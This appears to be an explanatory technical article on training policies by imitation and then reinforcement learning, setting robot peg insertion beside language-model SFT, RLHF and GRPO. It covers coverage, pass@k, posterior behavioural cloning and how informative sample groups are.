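# Imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning, and its counterpart in fine-tuning base and instruction-tuned language models

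## The two stages and how they appear in control and in language

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what a demonstrator did. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it to earn more reward from its own attempts. Engineers often use the two in that order. The system first copies recorded examples of a task until its behaviour is roughly sensible, then practises, and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, call this standard practice in fields from robotics to language. Many robot controllers and game-playing programs, and most of the language models behind chat assistants, are trained with some version of this sequence, though each field has its own names for the stages.

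A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A demonstration records the situations a demonstrator met and the actions they took. A reward is a number that scores an action or a whole attempt. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, uses supervised training to teach a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The starting policy, which papers also call the prior or the initialization, is the policy when reward training begins.

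### A robot arm and a peg

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained a robot arm to put a peg into a hole in a base. The arm starts each attempt holding the peg, which is 2 cm square and 12 cm long, between 1 and 5 cm above the base. The hole is 2.25 cm square, which leaves a little over a millimetre of clearance on each side, and its position changes at random between attempts. An attempt succeeds only if the peg goes in.

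The policy was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. For the first stage, people steered the real arm by remote control through 50 demonstrations, and a motion planner produced 500 more in a simulator. A policy that had only imitated these inserted the real peg 32.5% of the time. For the second stage the researchers let the policy practise in the simulator with RL, and kept training it on the real demonstrations at the same time, so that practice in an imperfect simulator would not pull it away from movements that work on the physical arm. Success on the real arm rose to 42.5%. (The paper gives no spread for either figure on this task, so the size of the gain deserves little weight.)

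This small experiment has the four parts that also matter in the language case: demonstrations, a starting policy, a source of reward, and an anchor, which is whatever keeps the policy close to the behaviour it imitated.

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) worked on a simulated version of the same problem, with a reward of 10 when the plug came within a small tolerance of its goal in the socket and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm hardly ever gets there, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Rewarding the arm for getting closer did not solve this, because the arm quickly settled against the outside of the socket and never explored the opening. Adding 100 human demonstrations, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task, let the arm learn from the success reward alone. Imitation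 alone did poorly on all four of their insertion tasks. Their method kept the demonstrations throughout training in the store of past experience from which the RL algorithm learned, and did not clone a separate policy first, so it did not have two clean stages.

### Next-token prediction as behavioural cloning

Write $s_h$ for the situation, or state, at step $h$, $a_h$ for the action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. Over a set of demonstrations indexed by $i$, each $H$ steps long, behavioural cloning minimizes

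$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(a_h^i \mid s_h^i).$$

Training raises the probability of the actions the demonstrator took. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) derives a loss of this form from the KL divergence between demonstrator and learner, which measures, in nats, how much one probability distribution differs from another. The probability of a whole recording is a product of factors for the environment's responses and factors for the policy's actions. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they can be dropped from the loss. This is why a robot can learn an insertion by behavioral cloning without a model of friction or contact.

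Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the translation to text. The prompt $z$ is the first state. Each token, a word or a fragment of one, is an action. The next state is simply the prompt plus every token so far, $s_{h+1} = (z, a_1, \dots, a_h)$. Put that into the formula above and it becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(a_h^i \mid z^i, a_1^i, \dots, a_{h-1}^i),$$

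which is the ordinary next-token loss for pretraining a language model. This is an identity and involves no approximation. Suppose the demonstrator moved the arm left and the policy had given that movement a probability of 0.2: the step adds $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$ nats to the loss. A language model that gave 0.2 to the word the author actually wrote pays the same 1.61, and if training lifts the probability to 0.8, the cost falls to 0.22 in both cases.

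The identity depends on the logarithmic loss, which robotics does not always use. In the classical theory that Foster and colleagues revisit, the loss counts mismatched actions, and Vecerik and colleagues trained their imitator to minimize squared distance. But some recent robot policies are trained exactly as language models are. *NAC* (2026) compresses arm movements into discrete tokens and trains a transformer to predict them one at a time with the standard cross-entropy loss.

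A more substantial difference is in what the actions affect. *PRISE* (2024), which calls next-token prediction a special case of behavioural cloning, points out that the state in text is only the past tokens, whereas a robot acts on a system with its own internal state. Appending a token to a given text always produces the same longer text, but the same downward push on a peg may seat it or jam it, depending on contact forces that the camera does not show. Practice also takes much less effort in text, since a model can sample a thousand continuations of one prompt without anyone resetting a table.

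In both control and language, the inputs a model sees in training also differ from those it sees in use. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the true preceding text during training, from generation, in which it continues text it produced itself. Similarly, a robot trained by behavioral cloning learns from states the demonstrator reached, then has to act in states that its own actions led to.

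RL closes that gap because it trains the policy on its own output. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the two objectives for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Imitation minimizes $-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)]$, the average negative log-probability of the expert responses $y^*$ in a fixed dataset $D$. RL maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$, the average reward $R$ over responses sampled from the current policy. A response that the policy never samples can therefore affect it only during imitation.

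### A language model imitates twice

Robots and language models use closely matching imitation losses, but their training pipelines are less alike. A language model goes through two rounds of imitation before it is trained on any reward. In the first, its developer trains it on a very large corpus to produce a base model. The demonstrators are all the people who wrote the corpus, good and bad, for every purpose, so a base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer a question. The second round, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is further next-token training on chosen pairs of prompt and response, so the main change is whose behaviour the model copies. The loss has the same form, and *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) writes it as the negative log-likelihood of the target output given the input.

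SFT can be brief. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from RL training, says that a few thousand examples are enough for a model to start imitating their format and phrasing. The search agent it describes needed some SFT before RL because its output was otherwise too malformed to grade. A short SFT stage run for this purpose is commonly called a "warm start" or a "cold start", the term used in *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of language-model research agents. The demonstrations at this stage often come from a model rather than a person. The survey describes developers collecting correct solutions from a stronger model, or repeatedly fine-tuning a model on data it generated itself.

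The choice between a base model and an instruction-tuned one therefore determines how much narrow imitation comes before RL, on top of the broad imitation that every language model has already done. Robotics has moved towards the same layering. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) start from a vision-language-action model, a type of model trained on tens of thousands of hours of varied demonstrations. They then fine-tune it on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of one task, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable, before starting RL.

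"Instruction-tuned" normally refers to a released assistant checkpoint, which has usually been through preference or reward training as well as SFT, so it is not the product of imitation alone. Anyone who starts RL from such a checkpoint is adding to earlier reward training, often without knowing exactly what that training rewarded. Comparing a base model with its released instruction-tuned version therefore varies at least two things at once, SFT and preference or reward training. To isolate the effect of imitation, an experimenter would have to compare the base model with the same model after SFT alone.

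Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to imitate human driving in 1988, and in 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined imitation of human games with RL. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the sequence to language-model assistants in 2022. In 2025 DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from a base model using RL without any SFT, which reopened the question of how much imitation is needed.

### Where the reward comes from

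Inserting a peg into a hole either succeeds or fails. Vecerik and colleagues had a program test the distance to the goal, while Xu and colleagues had a human supervisor mark each episode as a success (1) or a failure (0). Some language tasks allow a similar test. A verifiable reward is computed by checking, for example, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether code passes its unit tests.

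Many things people want from an assistant can't be checked this way. For example, no program can settle whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles these cases with a reward model. People, or an AI system standing in for them, compare responses to the same prompt, and a network is trained on the comparisons to score any new response. RL then uses these scores in place of human judgments.

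The two kinds of reward fail in different ways. A reward model is an estimate, and it is least reliable on responses unlike those in the comparisons it was trained on. Reinforcement learning may well push the policy toward such responses. A check has no such estimation error, but it covers only what it tests. Faulty reasoning that ends in the correct number still gets full reward, and so does wrong code that passes incomplete unit tests. The human labels in the Ethernet task are closer to the verifiable kind, since the supervisor reports a physical fact rather than a preference.

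The anchor takes several forms too. Shi and colleagues add the imitation loss on real demonstrations to the RL loss. Xu and colleagues penalize the squared distance between the chosen movement and the one the imitating model outputs, and they liken this to the KL penalties common elsewhere in RL. In language models the usual anchor is a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, a frozen policy that is most often a copy of the starting policy. The table matches the corresponding parts, with "reasoning training" meaning RL on problems with verifiable rewards, mainly mathematics and code.

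| Part | Robot control | RLHF | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Movements from a human operator or a motion planner | Chosen responses to prompts | Worked solutions, often from a stronger model; sometimes none |
| Starting policy | Cloned controller | Usually a model after SFT | Base, warm-started or instruction-tuned model |
| Source of reward | Test of success, or a human success label | Reward model | Verifiable reward |
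| Anchor | Penalty for leaving the imitated movement, or continued imitation loss | KL penalty towards the reference model | The same KL penalty, sometimes weak or absent |

### Counting successes with pass@k

Reward training can only reinforce successes that the policy sometimes produces, so it helps to have a measure of what a policy can do in many tries as well as in one. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

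$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$ with 16 tries and 99.4% with 100. So more than half of all batches of 16 samples contain a correct answer for RL to reinforce, even though single answers would usually suggest that the model cannot solve the problem. If $p = 0$, no number of tries helps. Pass@k at large $k$ is therefore a rough measure of coverage, the degree to which a policy gives non-negligible probability to the good behaviour that reward training would have to find.

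The formula applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the per-problem results, and putting the average $p$ into the formula instead gives the wrong answer, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, a model might solve the two problems in a test with probabilities 0.3 and 0.05, which gives a pass@1 of 17.5% and a pass@100 of 99.7%. If reward training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@100 falls to 50%, because no number of samples will now solve the second problem. Putting the new average $p$ of 0.45 into the formula would have given a pass@100 of nearly 100%. When single-sample success rises while pass@k at large $k$ stays level or falls, researchers call the pattern sharpening.

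## What imitation gives the starting policy, and what it leaves out

A starting policy gets its coverage from imitation, and imitation supplies it unevenly. When a task has few enough states to list in a table, and the policy is free to take any value in each cell, simple counting minimizes the behavioural cloning loss:

$$\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{T_h(s,a)}{T_h(s)}.$$

Here $T_h(s)$ is the number of demonstrations that passed through state $s$ at step $h$, and $T_h(s,a)$ is the number in which the demonstrator then took action $a$. If an operator reached a state 20 times and pushed down 15 of those times, the cloned policy pushes down with probability 0.75. The loss has no terms for a state that no demonstration reached, so Wagenmaker and colleagues have the cloned policy pick an action there uniformly at random.

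### How small mistakes compound

A person steering a robot arm keeps the peg close to upright, so few recordings contain a badly tilted peg. A cloned policy moves slightly differently and eventually tilts the peg further than the operator ever did. No demonstration covers that state, so the policy's next movement is little better than a guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from the demonstrations. Li, Rai and colleagues (2018), in *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Learn High-Level Policies on the ATRIAS Biped*, attribute this compounding error to the mismatch between training and use.

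Wagenmaker and colleagues quote a bound on the damage, which Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy over an episode of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For $S$ states and $T$ demonstrations,

$$J(\pi^{\text{dem}})-\mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)]\;\lesssim\;\frac{H^2\,S\,\log T}{T},$$

where $\pi^{\text{dem}}$ is the demonstrator and the sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The horizon $H$ enters twice. The chance that an episode runs into a state no demonstration reached is at most about $SH\log T/T$, because every step is another opportunity to stray. Once the policy has strayed nothing constrains it, and it can lose all the remaining reward, which may be as much as $H$. More states mean more cells of the table to fill, and more demonstrations fill them.

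In a task with 10 steps and 20 states, suppose the maximum total reward is 10. Ignoring the constant, the bound on the loss is about 1.8 with 10,000 demonstrations. With 1,000 it is about 13.8, which exceeds the maximum possible loss, so the bound gives no information. Doubling the horizon quadruples the bound, while doubling the demonstrations roughly halves it. These calculations don't predict the loss for a real robot or a language model, because a camera image or a long piece of text almost never recurs exactly and $S$ is effectively unlimited. Neural networks handle this by generalizing between similar states, which a table can't do.

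The bound is relative to the demonstrator, so even a perfect clone has the demonstrator's limits. Li and colleagues cloned a hand-designed controller for a two-legged robot. In simulation, the controller walked on flat ground but often fell within a few steps when the ground height varied, and the cloned network had the same trouble. They then trained the network with RL on ground that varied by up to 10 cm, and it learned to cross such ground with what they call a reasonable success rate. More accurate copying could not have achieved this, because the controller itself did not walk well on uneven ground.

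Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that, apart from the logarithm, no method that sees only the demonstrations can improve on the bound in general. This settles the case for cloning only when training ends there, so it doesn't establish that cloning is the best first stage before reinforcement learning.

### Why the best imitator can be a poor start

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove this with a small example. The task is a single choice among three levers. Lever A never gives a reward. Either B or C always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the learner doesn't know which. The demonstrator pulls A 96% of the time and B and C 2% each, so its average reward is 0.02.

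With 16 demonstrations, there is a 52% chance that every one of them shows lever A. The clone then pulls only A and earns nothing. This is a mere 0.02 below the demonstrator, so as an imitation it is excellent. As a start for RL it is useless. However long it practises, it pulls A, collects no reward, and gathers no evidence about the other two levers. Any learner that relies on its experience can only guess between B and C, and in at least one of the two possible worlds the guess costs half the available reward or more. (RL that deliberately tries actions outside the starting policy would escape the trap, but most fine-tuning methods learn from whatever the policy itself does.)

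What the clone lacks is demonstrator action coverage. A policy $\pi$ has this coverage with parameter $\gamma>0$ if, in every state and at every step,

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\cdot\pi_h^{\text{dem}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, for instance, the policy gives a probability of at least 0.5% to an action that the demonstrator takes 5% of the time. Finding a given action may then take $1/\gamma = 10$ times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrator.

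Cloning easily fails this test. If the demonstrator takes an action 5% of the time in some state, and 10 demonstrations pass through that state, the action is missing from all of them with probability $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$. The clone then gives it probability zero, so no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the definition and RL can never reinforce the action. In many tasks the omission does no harm, because the action was a mistake or another action works as well. The definition still requires the policy to cover rare actions, whether they are useful or mistaken. Wagenmaker and colleagues also state that coverage is necessary only in some cases and never guarantees that RL will be quick.

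### Adding randomness where the demonstrations are thin

If the clone acts uniformly at random a small fraction of the time, every action has positive probability. But it then also acts randomly in states where the demonstrations leave no doubt about what to do.

Suppose a task has 50 steps with two possible actions at each, and one wrong action loses the reward. A clone that has learned the task perfectly succeeds every time. If it acts at random on 5% of steps, half of those random choices are wrong, and success drops to $0.975^{50}\approx 28\%$. To keep success at 99%, it must act at random on only about 0.04% of steps. At that rate, if the demonstrations missed an action in some other state, the clone takes that action about once in 5,000 visits to the state, even if the demonstrator would have taken it half the time.

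Wagenmaker and colleagues prove this trade-off. They construct tasks in which a noisy clone that keeps the $H^2S\log T/T$ guarantee can have $\gamma$ no larger than about $\frac{1}{A}\cdot\frac{H^2S\log T}{T}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. Its guaranteed coverage therefore shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. More demonstrations make the clone more accurate, which leaves less room for noise, but some states are always visited by only one demonstration.

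Their alternative is posterior behavioural cloning. It treats the demonstrator's action probabilities in each state as unknown, begins with a uniform prior over them, and averages over what remains plausible once the demonstrations are in. For a table of states, the average is

$$\hat\pi_h^{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{T_h(s,a)+1}{T_h(s)+A}.$$

With 4 possible actions, the action missing from all 10 demonstrations now gets a probability of $(0+1)/(10+4)$, or about 7%. If 1,000 demonstrations had passed through the state without using that action, it would get 1/1,004, or about 0.1%. The extra randomness is largest in states with little data, where it does little harm because the clone may well be wrong there anyway.

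The policy in the theorems mixes the ordinary clone with a small share of the posterior estimate, which gets weight $1/\max\{A,H,\log(HT)\}$. For long tasks with many demonstrations, the estimate also needs some extra smoothing. The mixture keeps cloning's $H^2S\log T/T$ guarantee, up to a constant. With high probability, it also has coverage of roughly $\gamma\approx 1/(A+H)$ for actions the demonstrator takes with probability below about $1/A$. For more common actions, the coverage guarantee can be weaker by another factor of $A$. Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that no method with cloning's performance guarantee can raise $\gamma$ much above $1/A$, up to a logarithmic factor, so there is little room to improve coverage when the horizon $H$ is no larger than the number of actions $A$.

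A robot arm has continuous movements and never meets exactly the same state twice, so counting won't work. The practical version estimates uncertainty with an ensemble instead:

1. Draw several resampled copies of the demonstrations, with replacement, and train one small network on each to predict the demonstrator's action.
2. Measure how much the networks disagree in each recorded state. They agree where similar demonstrations are plentiful and diverge where they are few.
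3. Train the actual policy by ordinary imitation, but add random noise to each target action, with a spread that matches the disagreement in that state.

All of this is supervised learning and uses no reward. Resampling matches the theory only approximately. A related procedure, which adds noise to the recorded actions, samples exactly from the posterior when the demonstrator's actions follow a normal distribution with known variance. If that variance and the prior variance of the mean are both 1, the posterior variance of the mean is 1/2 after one demonstration and 1/100 after 99. In the experiments, however, resampling usually worked better than adding noise.

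### Robot results, and where the method does not win

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Robomimic and Libero, using diffusion policies, which produce a movement by removing noise from a random input in steps. The table gives success rates, in per cent, after a simple form of fine-tuning. The policy attempts the task 1,000 or 2,000 times, and a second network learns to score actions from those successes and failures. The robot then samples several actions at each step and takes the highest-scoring one.

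| Task | Cloning, 1,000 attempts | Uniform noise, 1,000 | Posterior, 1,000 | Cloning, 2,000 attempts | Uniform noise, 2,000 | Posterior, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.1 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

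The posterior method's gain on Libero is large, at 22 points over cloning after 1,000 attempts and 27 after 2,000, though the paper's appendix shows that each figure comes from only two pretraining runs. Uniform noise gains 10 or 11 points over cloning, so a good part of the benefit comes from adding any noise. On Can with 1,000 attempts, uniform noise beats the posterior method, and on Square with 2,000, the posterior method's lead of 2.4 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.2.

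Before fine-tuning the methods were almost level. On Libero, plain cloning succeeded 22.2% of the time and posterior cloning 23.5%. On Lift plain cloning was slightly ahead, 71.0% to 69.7%. Policies with nearly the same score at the start thus ended far apart on Libero, which is the best evidence in the paper that the starting score leaves out something important. (Lift is odd, because 71.0% is higher than the 59.4% that cloning reached after 1,000 attempts. The experiments used different numbers of demonstrations for different fine-tuning methods, so the two figures may belong to different policies.)

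The advantage also appeared with two RL algorithms, DSRL and DPPO. DSRL trains the random input that the diffusion policy turns into movements. With DSRL, posterior cloning reached 75% success on Lift and Can with about half the samples that plain cloning needed. With DPPO, which changes the network's weights directly, posterior cloning reduced the samples needed on Square by a similar amount. These runs started from only 5 to 30 demonstrations per task, a range that favors posterior cloning. With 50 demonstrations on Square, plain cloning and uniform noise did as well as posterior cloning under DSRL, as the theory predicts, because the uncertainty disappears with enough data.

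The real-arm experiment used 10 recorded demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, plain cloning improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 trials, and posterior cloning from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, which nobody had demonstrated, plain cloning improved from 2 to 10 and posterior cloning from 4 to 16. With 20 trials each, the gap between 16 and 10 could easily be due to chance. The corn result is firmer, but posterior cloning was already ahead on that task before practice.

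Another experiment, on Lift, used one policy to collect the 2,000 practice attempts and another to supply the candidate actions afterwards. Using the plain clone for both gave a success rate of 68.1%, and using the posterior clone for both gave 81.3%. Practice by the plain clone with actions from the posterior clone did just as well, at 82.7%, but practice by the posterior clone with actions from the plain clone gave only 29.4%. So on this task the wider posterior policy helped by offering better actions to choose from, and its practice data added nothing. In the lever example, by contrast, the plain clone failed because its practice data contained nothing to learn from. The plain clone often succeeds on Lift, so its practice there is already informative.

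### The coverage principle in language models

Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether posterior cloning would help a language model. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the same gap in language models. Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average next-token loss on text the model has not seen. A lower value means better imitation, but not necessarily a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

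One of their experiments trains small transformers to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the graphs the demonstrator picks among the valid paths by one rule, and in the other 10% by the opposite rule. The prompt reveals which kind of graph it is, but only through a calculation too hard for the model to learn. If the task were a single two-way choice, a model that split its probability evenly would have a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats, a single-sample success rate of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. A model that always put 90% on the common rule would lower its cross-entropy to 0.33 nats and raise its single-sample success to 82%, but its pass@8 would fall to 95.7%, because on the rarer graphs it would give the right answer only a tenth of the time. In the actual experiment, the KL divergence from the demonstrator kept falling through fine-tuning, while coverage improved for a while and then got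 worse. This resembles sharpening, but it happens before any reward training.

To measure what cross-entropy misses, Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile. Draw a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ from the data distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$, and compare the probability that the data and the model $\hat\pi$ each give to the whole response:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\mathbb{P}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

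The coverage profile is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so a low value is good despite the name. In the two-way example with $N=8$, the even split scores 0 and the 90/10 split scores 10%. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. For example, a response that turns up once in 1,000 examples has a 61% chance of being absent from a training set of 500. If it is absent, a model fitted by pure counting gives it probability zero. That makes the KL divergence infinite but adds only 0.1% to the coverage profile, at any $N$.

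Length makes KL misleading too, because it adds up over tokens. Chen and colleagues show that $\text{Cov}_N \le \text{KL}/(\log N - 1)$. By this bound, a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ needs about $e^{\text{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples. With a divergence of 2 nats over a whole response and a failure rate of 10%, that is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Real models need far fewer. When the researchers lengthened the graphs from 8 to 16 and 24 layers, KL at the end of training grew in proportion, while coverage hardly changed.

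Their explanation, the coverage principle, is that next-token training achieves good coverage well before it achieves low KL divergence. If a model makes a training response $N$ times too rare, its loss on that response is $\log N$ nats higher than the true distribution's. A model that does this on many responses can't have the lowest training loss, because lucky gains on the other responses can't make up the difference. The resulting bound shrinks with more training examples and doesn't explicitly depend on response length. Part of it also shrinks as $N$ grows, but the part due to responses missing from the training set does not.

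Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that its shortfall from a target policy is of the same order as the coverage profile measured against that policy, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for a small shortfall. In the graph experiment, the coverage profile and KL predicted success about equally well for small $N$, but the profile was the better predictor for large $N$. Chen and colleagues also propose choosing between checkpoints by coverage instead of cross-entropy.

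This is consistent with the lever example, where a missing 4% led to complete failure, because Chen and colleagues assume that the data contain correct responses reasonably often. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a profile of $\varepsilon$ at level $N/10$ translates into a failure rate of up to about $10\varepsilon$. The lever demonstrator is right only 2% of the time, so the multiplier is 50, and 50 times 4% exceeds 100%, which means the theory gives no guarantee. A rare but essential behaviour shown in few demonstrations is therefore a problem on both accounts. Wagenmaker and colleagues add that normalizing the size of gradient steps, the training change Chen and colleagues propose, would not solve it.

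Chen and colleagues list several other simplifications. Their main theorem requires that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, and it applies to the model with the lowest possible training loss. For plain stochastic gradient descent in a single pass over the data, they show that coverage can deteriorate as responses get longer, and they use gradient normalization to fix this. They assume that prompts have the same distribution before and after post-training, and that the data come as pairs of prompt and response, which is closer to SFT than to pretraining. The coverage profile also counts whole responses, so a model that reaches the right answer by different reasoning looks worse than it is. The profile can't be computed directly for ordinary text, because the true probability of a human-written response is unknown. They cite evidence that current RL methods can fail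 without coverage, but the minimal conditions for RL to succeed remain unknown.

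## How reward training draws on the starting policy

Reward training updates a policy using the policy's own answers. The starting policy produces the first batch, and later batches come from policies that have moved away from it one update at a time. The answers the starting policy is likely to give therefore determine which answers are available to reward.

### The policy gradient

Write $R(y)$ for the reward of a response $y$ to a fixed prompt $x$. The policy's average reward on that prompt is a sum over every possible response:

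$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y).$$

Changing the parameters $\theta$ changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because there are far too many possible responses. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, which means that $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this into the sum gives

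$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so a few samples can estimate it. The simplest algorithm that follows it is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples some responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward.

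Behavioural cloning also raises the log-probabilities of responses, but the responses come from the demonstrator and all have the same weight. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, a REINFORCE update is an imitation step on the policy's own correct answers, so a batch with no correct answers produces no update.

Rare correct answers also become more likely only slowly, on average. Suppose the policy has an adjustable score for each complete response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If the only correct response has probability $p$, the expected gradient on its score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, about 0.001 at $p=0.001$, and zero at $p=0$.

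A real network uses shared parameters to score all its responses rather than storing a separate score for each, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of similar answers that the policy did not sample. This is how practice on one problem can help with another, and it is the main reason the calculations below are only a guide.

Most algorithms also subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and use $R(y)-b$ as the weight. Probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the expected update unchanged. The baseline reduces random variation between batches and gives below-average answers a negative weight, so failures now affect the update. But when an update makes a wrong answer less likely, most of the freed probability goes to other answers that were already likely, so failures alone do little to make a rare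 correct answer more likely.

### Scoring answers against each other

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, gets its baseline from a second network, called a critic or value network, which learns to predict the reward from the text so far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model in 2024, needs no such network. As *Part I* (2025), a study of RL techniques for language-model reasoning, sets out, the policy samples $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest:

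$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training weights every token of an answer by that answer's advantage. In a group of 8 with one correct answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. With four correct answers, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

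GRPO takes the rest of its update from PPO. Training may take several steps on the same batch, so the policy moves away from the version that produced the answers. The objective multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Once this ratio is too far from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, clipping stops that token's advantage term from changing the policy further. A KL penalty also keeps the policy near the reference model.

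If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. The rewards from such a group don't change the policy, though the KL penalty may still pull it back towards the reference model.

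*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it makes their advantages larger. The advantage of a single success among 8 attempts is 1.75 times that of a success in an evenly split group without the division, and 2.65 times with it. The larger advantages help on hard prompts, but only once the policy has produced a success.

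### How often a group is informative

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each independent try, a group of 8 contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8.$$

The table gives this chance for groups of 8, and the corresponding figures for larger groups.

| Chance of success per answer | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
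| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the policy solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. At $p=0.001$, it takes about 125 groups, or 1,000 answers, to get one informative group.

If a warm start, such as a short SFT stage, raises the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.1, the share of informative groups rises about 70-fold, from 0.8% to 57%. The same stage would barely increase that share on a prompt that the model already solves half the time, and would reduce it if it pushed success close to 100%.

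Larger groups help less than the table suggests. At $p=0.001$, moving from 8 to 64 answers raises the chance of an informative group from 0.8% to 6.2%, but it requires eight times as many answers. Eight groups of 8 on eight equally hard prompts would produce about 0.064 informative groups on average, against 0.062 for one group of 64. So a larger group makes success on a particular hard prompt more likely without reducing the average number of answers needed per success. A lone success in a group of $G$ answers gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 7.9 in a group of 64.

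Choosing different prompts requires no extra sampling. In a set of 1,000 prompts, for example, the policy might solve 500 with probability 0.001, 300 with probability 0.1 and 200 with probability 0.99. Sampling one group of 8 responses per prompt would give about 190 informative groups, 171 of them from the 300 prompts of medium difficulty. The hardest 500 prompts would use half the computation but supply only about four informative groups, so a trainer who drops them loses little at first.

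A curriculum starts with prompts of medium difficulty and adds harder ones later. This works if training on the medium prompts improves the policy on the harder ones. If that training raises the success rate on the hard prompts from 0.001 to 0.01, they become nearly ten times as likely to give an informative group. Whether the improvement transfers depends on what the problems have in common, so it can't be predicted from the success rates alone.

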